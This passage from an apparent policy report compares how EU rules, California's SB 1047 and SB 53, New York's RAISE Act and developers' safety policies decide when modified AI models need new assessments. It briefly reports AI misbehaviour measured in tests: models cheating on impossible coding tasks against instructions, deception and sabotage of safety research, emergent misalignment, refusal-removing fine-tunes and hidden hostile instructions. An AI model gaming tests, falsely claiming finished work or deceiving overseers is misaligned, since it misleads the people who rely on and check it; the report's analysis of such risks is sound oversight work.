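xAI (2026) has a looser rule. In its June framework, it commits to a full assessment at least once a year and says that it "may" run smaller evaluations at points such as the release of an updated model. Under Measure 1.2, signatories have to run lighter tests at appropriate points, and Measure 7.6 normally requires a full assessment of their most capable models every six months. xAI could meet both requirements by doing more than its framework promises, or it could avoid some of the six-monthly updates through the exceptions.

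No developer seems to have publicly claimed similarly safe status in a 2026 Model Report, but this is weak evidence that nobody uses it. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office and may not have to publish a summary for a version with the status, so the AI Office could be the only outsider that sees the justification.

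## California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The European Commission compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used to train the original model. Lawmakers in California and New York used fixed amounts of compute instead.

California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill still matters as a design because it specified which modified versions the original model's assessment would cover. A narrower successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

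### Covered models and their derivatives

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was a "covered model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer, with a developer's duties.

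At the chip speed and $2 hourly price used earlier for the EU's criterion, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $34 million, so the compute condition would have decided most cases. The $10 million condition would have mattered only if the price fell below about 60 cents an hour.

Lesser changes produced a "covered model derivative". The bill listed four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
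- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, subject to a puzzling condition about cost
- a copy combined with other software.

Fine-tuning meant adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Simple rounding and merging use no new data, so both would have fallen under the second kind. If the January model had been a covered model, its four modified versions would probably have had the following status:

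| Version | Status under SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Hobbyist's 4-bit version | Derivative |
| Merge with a coding model | Derivative of the January model, and of the coding model too if that was covered |
| Hospital's fine-tuned model | Uncertain, because the fine-tuning cost far less than $10 million |
| Developer's updated snapshot | New covered model if the update met both fine-tuning conditions; otherwise probably a derivative |

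The boundaries were not always clear. Quantization methods such as GPTQ use sample text to choose how to round the model's weights, so a lawyer could have argued that they expose the model to additional data. Distillation mostly fell outside the list, because a student model trained from random weights is not a copy of its teacher. Such a student would have been covered only if its own training was large enough.

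The rule in the last row of the table differs from the EU's approach, which treats all of an original developer's updates as part of one model. Under SB 1047, a large enough round of fine-tuning would have created a new covered model even if the original developer had done the fine-tuning.

### What a derivative inherited

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before releasing a covered model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill did not require a separate assessment for each derivative of a covered model.

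Other duties did extend to derivatives. Before training, the developer had to write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The protocol had to explain in detail how the tests dealt with post-training modifications. It also had to address the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model that might cause critical harm. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against harm from the model and its derivatives.

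The original assessment would thus have carried over to derivatives by default, if the developer had tried to anticipate them. An early draft of the bill, reproduced by the legislative database LegiPlex, already required developers to make a safety determination only for models that were not derivatives, but to allow for possible later modifications when they did.

A developer had to send California's Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release or use. Section 22603(h)(2) waived this requirement for a derivative if the developer had already submitted a statement for the original model.

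Suppose a company released a covered model in January and updated it in April with fine-tuning that took 10²⁵ operations and cost about $11 million. The company would not have needed a new statement in April. Its next annual statement would have had to cover the harm that derivatives might cause, but that could have come nine months after people started using the updated model. If the update had taken 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would have needed a new assessment before release and a new statement soon after.

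Some duties applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer had to be able to shut these down, protect them from theft and report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours. The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk were not limited to derivatives under the developer's control.

### Were cheap fine-tunes derivatives?

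Section 22602(f)(3) defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. The cost condition is odd because, read literally, it excludes every fine-tune that costs $10 million or less. At the price above, only fine-tunes using between about 9 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations would qualify.

Strangely, an untouched copy of the model and a copy that someone had spent $20 million improving would both have counted as derivatives, but a copy whose refusals someone had removed for $500 would not.

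Under the common reading of SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible for cheaper fine-tunes. The grammar allows this reading if "costing over $10 million" describes the threshold and not the fine-tune itself. A derivative is then any copy whose fine-tuning fell short of the threshold of "3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million", as a $500 fine-tune clearly would.

The drafting history supports the same reading. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill in which the fine-tuning threshold had no cost condition. Adding that condition to the definition of a covered model kept people who fine-tune on a modest budget from counting as developers. The same words were used in the definition of a derivative, which they seem to have narrowed by accident. The bill also instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and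 a law against catastrophic misuse is unlikely to have been meant to exempt the cheapest way of removing a safeguard.

The common reading seems better, but a company facing penalties could still have relied on the bill's literal wording, and no court ever decided between the two. The literal reading would have weakened mainly the duty to protect derivatives with safeguards. The bill separately defined "post-training modification" to include any fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever the cost. A developer's testing procedure would have had to address these modifications even if the resulting copy was not technically a derivative. And if $500 of fine-tuning could make a model capable of advising on weapons, the developer might have been unable to release the original, because of the unreasonable risk that it would "materially enable" critical harm.

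### Who answers for published weights

The original developer's responsibility for other people's modifications was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047, especially for open-weight models. Opponents objected that the developer could not see or stop these modifications. An open-weight developer also could not have relied on the model's refusals as a safeguard, since others can easily remove them.

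Opponents also worried that "reasonable care" was vague. A violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, those maximums would be roughly $11 million and $34 million at the price above, before any damages. A developer couldn't have passed this liability on through its licence, because the bill made such terms void. If keeping the weights private was the safest legal course, researchers and small companies that depend on open models would have suffered.

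Supporters could reply that the original developer decides to publish the model, which is the one decision nobody can undo. The developer also has the money and expertise to test for dangerous capabilities, which a hobbyist with a laptop lacks. The bill did not require a guarantee of safety. It excluded harm from information that ordinary people could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. Williams and colleagues later reached a similar view of who should bear the main duty.

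Much of this disagreement is about whether a developer can predict how others will modify its model. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss in 2025 suggests that it can, to some extent. But for as long as people used a model, SB 1047 would have left its original developer responsible for modifications costing up to about $34 million, more than OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend. There is a strong case for holding a developer responsible for dangers it could have found before release, but a much weaker one if someone modifies the model in 2028 using a teacher model nobody had in 2025. A court might have drawn that distinction under "reasonable care", but perhaps only after a disaster.

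The two sides also disagreed about what should happen after a bad test result. If the worst-case version of a model could help someone kill thousands of people, the bill would probably have prevented the developer from publishing the weights. Supporters saw this as the point of the bill, but many opponents thought it threatened open frontier models.

Newsom raised a different objection in his veto message: the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and a state working group then produced a report on the subject, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

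### How SB 53 counts later training

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The law dropped the category of covered model derivatives. It does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison of the two texts, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition no longer includes a cost condition. The operation count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

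A developer can therefore cross the threshold gradually. If pre-training takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the first round of post-training takes 1.5 × 10²⁵, the total of 9.5 × 10²⁵ is too low for the model to count as a frontier model. Another round of 10²⁵ brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, which makes the updated version a frontier model. Counting operations cumulatively closes a loophole that SB 1047 may have left, since its separate threshold for fine-tuning applied only to models that were already covered.

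The rule is less clear when two companies are involved. Suppose company A trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes it, and company B fine-tunes it with 10²². The result is a frontier model if A's compute counts. But most duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the law defines as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on a frontier model to meet the threshold. B itself has used a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

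It makes more sense to count A's compute when classifying the model and only B's own compute when classifying B. One could argue that B's total also includes A's original training run, because the law's method of counting includes it. Anyone who fine-tuned an open frontier model, including a student with one rented chip, would then become a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

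This reading leaves a gap, because a frontier model could have no frontier developer. If company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and company B adds 5 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.4 × 10²⁶, but neither company has used more than 10²⁶.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is much more lenient than the EU's one-third criterion. Cursor's Composer 2 appears to exceed the EU criterion ninefold but is almost certainly too small for SB 53, even counting the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, the model it was built on. If a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from Kimi K2.5, the total would reach 10²⁶ only if Kimi's training took 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Because Kimi has 32 billion active parameters, that would require about 130 trillion training tokens, which is implausible.

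### A term that companies define for themselves

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all this in a system card.

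The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also interpret the term, but they do not have to publish their reasoning.

The business version from the previous section refused 71% of requests for help with biological weapons, while the original refused 96%. A developer whose framework defines a substantial modification as a large gain in capability would not need to produce a new report for this version. If the framework also mentioned safeguards, the change would probably count. The EU Code of Practice also leaves "material" undefined, but it lists changes in propensities among the possible reasons for a new assessment.

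SB 53 also does not clearly require new tests when a modification is substantial. A large developer must summarise the assessments it conducted under its own framework. If that framework allows the developer to keep relying on old biology results after a small update, the developer could presumably summarise those results again, as long as it did not mislead anyone about their age or relevance.

The advantage of this arrangement is that a company can choose criteria that suit its models and revise them as methods improve. *Regulating the Frontier* defends the general approach, arguing that technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their own commitments. The law requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, so the criteria in it bind the company only to the extent that they are clear.

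A developer's framework under SB 53 does not have to discuss what outsiders might do with published weights. The law requires developers to describe how they protect *unreleased* weights from unauthorised modification, but it has no equivalent of SB 1047's instruction to test for later modifications. An open-weight developer could assess the released version, publish its report and have no further duty to consider modified versions that others make.

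### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI placed in its "High" risk category for cybersecurity.

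Nolan (2026) reports the allegation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour, such as deception and sabotage of safety research, for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before release.

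OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

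The meaning of "substantially modified" did not matter here. OpenAI had published a system card, and SB 53 would have required the same disclosures whether GPT-5.3-Codex was a new model or a modified one. No public dispute in 2026 seems to have depended on the meaning of that term.

Part of the argument was still about whether evidence from one version applies to the next. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and it doubted that the successor could lack the relevant ability. This is a reasonable cause for suspicion but not proof, since "long-range autonomy" in OpenAI's framework might require more than those benchmarks measure. The admitted ambiguity is more worrying, because if a company can clarify its own trigger in the safety report released with a model, outsiders cannot know beforehand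 what the company has promised to do.

### New York's replaced clause on distillation

New York first took a different approach to modified models. The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) classified a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, or if its developer distilled it from such a model at a compute cost of over $5 million. The bill defined distillation to cover only student models that were smaller than their teachers and had similar capabilities.

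This clause addressed a real weakness of compute thresholds, which is that distillation adds little to the compute they count. But it would have covered fewer distilled models than it seems, because the duties applied only to "large developers", who had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A newcomer that distilled a single model for $6 million would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have stopped large companies from treating their own distilled models as exempt.

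Even then, many student models would have cost too little to train to reach the $5 million threshold. Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run. At the price used above, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the earlier assumption about the length of DeepSeek's samples, training its 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over them took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which would cost less than $1,000.

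The distillation clause never took effect. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in January 2026, repealed the original article and replaced it with one worded much like SB 53. The current statutory definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and do not mention distillation. Some legal commentary, including an article in the National Law Review, describes the distillation clause as part of the law, but that description fits only the earlier text.

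The replacement also removed a duty to test whether others could modify a model, or combine it with other software, in ways that would increase the risk of critical harm. As in California, developers must publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version, and large developers must also explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. New York asks them to describe this "in detail", which might discourage the vaguest answers. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

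Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The new law includes a section on rulemaking authority, so New York may be able to clarify "substantially modified" without another statute.

### Leading models below the threshold

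SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both based on the assumption that the models most in need of oversight take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. These figures include post-training, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified in a post linked in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so the models remain below the threshold even under the law's broad way of counting.

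SB 53 does not count a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, and it requires no transparency report for that model or its modified versions. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but another company could lawfully release an equally capable model without one. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, so it would still cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

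The threshold is still of some use. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer, and SB 53 covers its strongest models. But Nesov also estimates that training methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. A model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would then take only 10²⁶, which is not above the threshold. These numbers are an outsider's guesses, though they fit Kaplan's view that most of the recent growth in capability has come from better algorithms.

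Distillation could widen the gap. Nesov speculates that one of the smaller Claude models learned partly from a larger one. If a company trained a distilled model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of about $56 million, neither state's law would treat it as a frontier model. New York's original clause would have covered it if the model it learned from was large and expensive enough.

Outsiders also struggle to tell which models are covered, so a regulator would have to ask the company. Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ operations but is now considering a figure about a quarter of that, which would put those models just below the threshold instead of well above it.

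Kaplan discusses another way to track progress at the frontier, pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. This would capture better algorithms as well as extra compute. But it would help little in deciding when a modified version needs a new assessment, because it ignores reinforcement learning. Two versions built on the same pre-trained model have the same pre-training loss even if one is far better at hacking.

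### Fixed and relative thresholds

For a modifier, the difference between a fixed threshold and a relative one depends on the size of the original model. The table shows how much compute a modifier could add before crossing each threshold, assuming for SB 53 and the RAISE Act that only the modifier's own compute counts.

| Rule | Original trained with 10²⁶ | Original trained with 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
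| SB 1047 (never law) | 3 × 10²⁵, or 30% of the original | 3 × 10²⁵, or 6% |
| EU one-third criterion | 3.3 × 10²⁵, or 33% | 1.7 × 10²⁶, or 33% |
| EU fallback, if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 3% | 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 0.7% |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10²⁶, or 100% | 10²⁶, or 20% |

For the smaller original, SB 1047 and the EU criterion set nearly the same threshold. A company that spends $56 million to add 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds both. For the larger original, the same modification uses only 10% of the original compute, so the company has no new duties under the EU criterion, but SB 1047 would still have made it a developer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not make it a frontier developer in either case.

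A fixed threshold is stricter for modifiers of large models, which is why the Commission chose a relative one. Training a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations, and SB 1047's limit would have allowed a modifier to train it on another 10 trillion tokens. Training a model with 1.1 trillion parameters on 75 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the same limit would have allowed about 4.5 trillion more tokens. The relative threshold allows 11 trillion for the first model and 25 trillion for the second. If a modification's effect depends mainly on how much new data the model sees compared with its original training, the relative threshold is fairer.

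The fixed threshold is easier to apply because a modifier needs to know its own compute and whether the original model is covered, but not exactly how much compute the original took. The rule therefore needs no fallback like the EU's. A fixed threshold also suits worst-case fine-tuning, which uses an absolute budget. Under SB 1047, an original developer could have planned for modifications costing up to about $34 million, whatever the size of its model. Under the EU's criterion, the developer of the larger model would have to foresee the effects of modifications costing up to about $187 million.

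Both kinds of threshold weaken as training methods improve. If each operation becomes three times as effective, 3 × 10²⁵ operations will do what 9 × 10²⁵ did before. The relative threshold weakens when someone modifies an old model with new methods, because a third of the original compute can then have as much effect as all of it did. Neither threshold covers a small fine-tune that removes a model's refusals.

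SB 1047 had a sensible default for modifications below its threshold. On the common reading, the modified model would have remained a derivative, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over it. If four modifiers in a row each added 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a covered model, and each round counted separately, none of them would have become a developer, but under this reading the original developer would have remained responsible for every version. The EU criterion also relies on the original provider to foresee small modifications, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act make nobody responsible for them.

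SB 1047 would also have required a state agency to update both of the bill's compute thresholds every year. Early drafts of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power over the definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final law only requires the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the legislature. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that the thresholds might not keep pace with training techniques. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which they cannot do under the present threshold.

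## When developers re-test a new release

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave large developers to decide which modifications are substantial enough to need a new report. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with voluntary safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote theirs before these laws, with their own rules about when to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities. The first versions of these three policies set numerical triggers for re-testing. The current versions keep a few deadlines but otherwise depend on the company's judgement of how much a model has changed.

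### Effective compute

Training methods improve, so an operation in 2026 achieves more than one did in 2023. Effective compute adjusts for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, defines it as roughly the compute that training a model would have taken without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. In simplified form:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

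Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains its successor with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and methods that make each operation three times as effective. The successor uses twice the training compute but six times the effective compute.

Developers have to infer the efficiency gain from results. One measure Anthropic suggested is cross-entropy loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. With fixed methods, the loss falls along a predictable curve as compute increases. Suppose the older methods follow the curve

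loss = 2 × (C / 10²⁵)^(−0.05)

and the successor reaches a loss of 1.83. The older methods would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to get there, so that is the successor's effective compute.

Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, aimed for testing after every sixfold increase, which it equated with a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. That conversion fits the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a sixfold increase in compute gives a model about 2.4 times as large (√6 ≈ 2.4). OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for testing after every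 twofold increase or major algorithmic breakthrough.

Because loss misses much of what post-training adds, Anthropic also promised to test every three months, and Google aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The time limit would often have come before a fourfold increase in effective compute. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates a year of normal progress in which compute and efficiency each increase threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months.

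Both companies also wanted a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic tried to design tests that would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the danger point is 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the warning point is 10²⁶. A model tested just below 10²⁶ would not trigger the warning, but its next test would come before 4 × 10²⁶. That test would trigger the warning, and the model's effective compute could still grow by at least half before reaching the danger point. Google planned a gap between the warning and danger points about as large as its testing interval, which left little room for delay.

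### From numbers to judgement

In an October 2024 self-review on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic said it had finished its latest tests three days behind its own schedule. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and those in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said its techniques could not yet predict such a buffer with confidence.

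Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Under the new rule, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, now judged by automated tests in risky fields, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also let the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, order an assessment at any time.

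In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the multiple. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

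A system card counts as a public analysis, so the baseline for that comparison can drift with each small update. Risk Reports limit this drift because they must cover every public model at least twice a year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) also dropped the multiple. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Examples include frontier models, major new agents, and changes in access such as publishing a model's weights. Incremental updates and distilled models are covered if they show an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A developer is unlikely to notice such a gain without testing for it, so this rule depends on automated tests that need few resources, which OpenAI runs first.

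The rule also covers only the risks OpenAI tracks. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that the rewrite stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. If an update made a model much more manipulative but no better at biology, hacking or AI research, the framework would not require a new assessment, though the EU Code of Practice might. OpenAI now has a second document for such legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its public summary under the Code. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it launched this second document in May.

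Google DeepMind's current rule calls for a light check after each post-training run. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) treats all versions as one model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The company may test more often if progress is using up its safety buffer, and it may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

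| Company | First triggers | Current triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute; every 3 months | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; a "significantly more capable" public model; a significantly riskier internal one | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Twofold effective compute; a major algorithmic breakthrough | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
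| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute; 3 months of fine-tuning progress | A new frontier model; a later version whose capability gains could undermine the case for acceptable risk | Internal governance bodies |

Employees or executives make all these decisions. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, receive each Risk Report. They have to approve it only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers' models. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that framework's new section on governance thin. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency of the Risk Reports but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

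Developers can judge a model's risks quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports on tests of Astra, then an unreleased model. Within days of the latest results, OpenAI had combined them with experts' assessments and concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, which it could not have determined from any multiple of effective compute.

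Dropping the multiples probably took little away from outsiders, who could not measure effective compute anyway. They can check a publication deadline much more easily. GovAI also prefers that companies be honest about their constraints rather than make commitments they won't keep. But words such as "significantly" let a company wait until it has seen the results to decide how large a change must be to count. A number fixed in advance would have made that harder.

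### What Anthropic repeated for Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than eleven weeks after Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the new version met neither condition for being notably more capable, so the policy required no new tests for catastrophic risks. The company ran automated ones voluntarily, together with shorter versions of its other safety tests. Some of the results:

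| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to requests that break the rules | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks, despite instructions not to | 19% | 18% |

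The refusal tests were in English only. To test alignment, an AI auditor based on Opus 4 held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, using 290 extreme scenarios. Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4 and otherwise behaved much like it. The two models cheated on coding tests at the same average rate, but small increases on some tests led Anthropic to suspect that Opus 4.1 might cheat slightly more in real use.

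Anthropic did not repeat its trials with human participants or its sessions with expert testers, or ask its government partners for a new evaluation. For those, it relied on the findings in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 because it judged the improvements incremental. It also kept Opus 4's stricter safeguards, so the new version could be as capable as Opus 4 or more so, provided it stayed clearly below the next threshold.

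The results mostly support that decision, but the tests could not have detected a moderate change. If the margins on the biology questions are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the scores are compatible with a gain of more than 10 points. A difference of two hacking challenges out of 35 is just as inconclusive.

Anthropic's threshold for the software test was 21 of the 42 problems. Opus 4 fell 4.4 problems short and Opus 4.1 fell 2.6 short, so one small update covered about two fifths of the distance. Two more updates of the same size would have passed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1*, the coding company Windsurf, a customer, found that the gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 on its own benchmark was roughly as large as the gain from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, which belong to different model generations.

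Re-testing also exposed a mistake in the original assessment. The Opus 4 system card had reported that the model cheated on 5% of impossible coding tasks when told not to. The correct figure was 19%, and Anthropic corrected the card in September. If Anthropic had compared Opus 4.1's rate of 18% with the published 5%, it would have concluded that cheating had more than tripled. A developer that reuses old results without re-running the old model also keeps any mistakes in them.

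### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI published much less when it released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are the industry's main tool for telling the public what safety tests a company has run. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a card more important. OpenAI reported that the model scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o.

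OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less capable than o3. The same day, the company opened a web page to publish safety results for its models more regularly.

The comparison with o3 is a good argument about dangerous capabilities, because if o3 is better in every relevant field and its risks are acceptable, a weaker model is unlikely to add much danger. However, OpenAI did not publish o3's system card until two days after releasing GPT-4.1, so developers could not check the argument at first. The argument also does not cover refusals or propensities, which can get worse in a weaker model.

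Outsiders soon reported differences of that kind. Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, found that training on insecure code misaligned GPT-4.1 substantially more often than GPT-4o. The security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. Neither result shows that the release was unacceptable, but customers replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 needed to know about such changes. OpenAI could have reported them in a short addendum like the one for Opus 4.1.

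### Addenda for coding models

OpenAI has often published an addendum to the original model's system card when releasing a specialised version. In May 2025, it did this for codex-1, a version of o3 with extra reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The addendum focused on the risks of a coding agent, such as requests for malware, hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and false claims to have finished a task. Readers had to consult the o3 card for the model's general background.

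OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September with an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. It had treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and it treated the coding version the same way. Carrying over a cautious verdict needs little new evidence, because a mistake would at worst lead to an unnecessary safeguard. If a developer wrongly carries over a low-risk verdict, people may use a dangerous model without the right protection.

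When a developer updates a coding model, a low-risk rating for cybersecurity is the one most likely to become wrong, since finding and fixing bugs is similar to finding and exploiting them. GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the SB 53 dispute, is an example. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.2-Codex had been rated High for cybersecurity, so reusing their rating for the new version would have been wrong. OpenAI ran new tests and gave the model its own full system card.

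### What re-testing found in 2026

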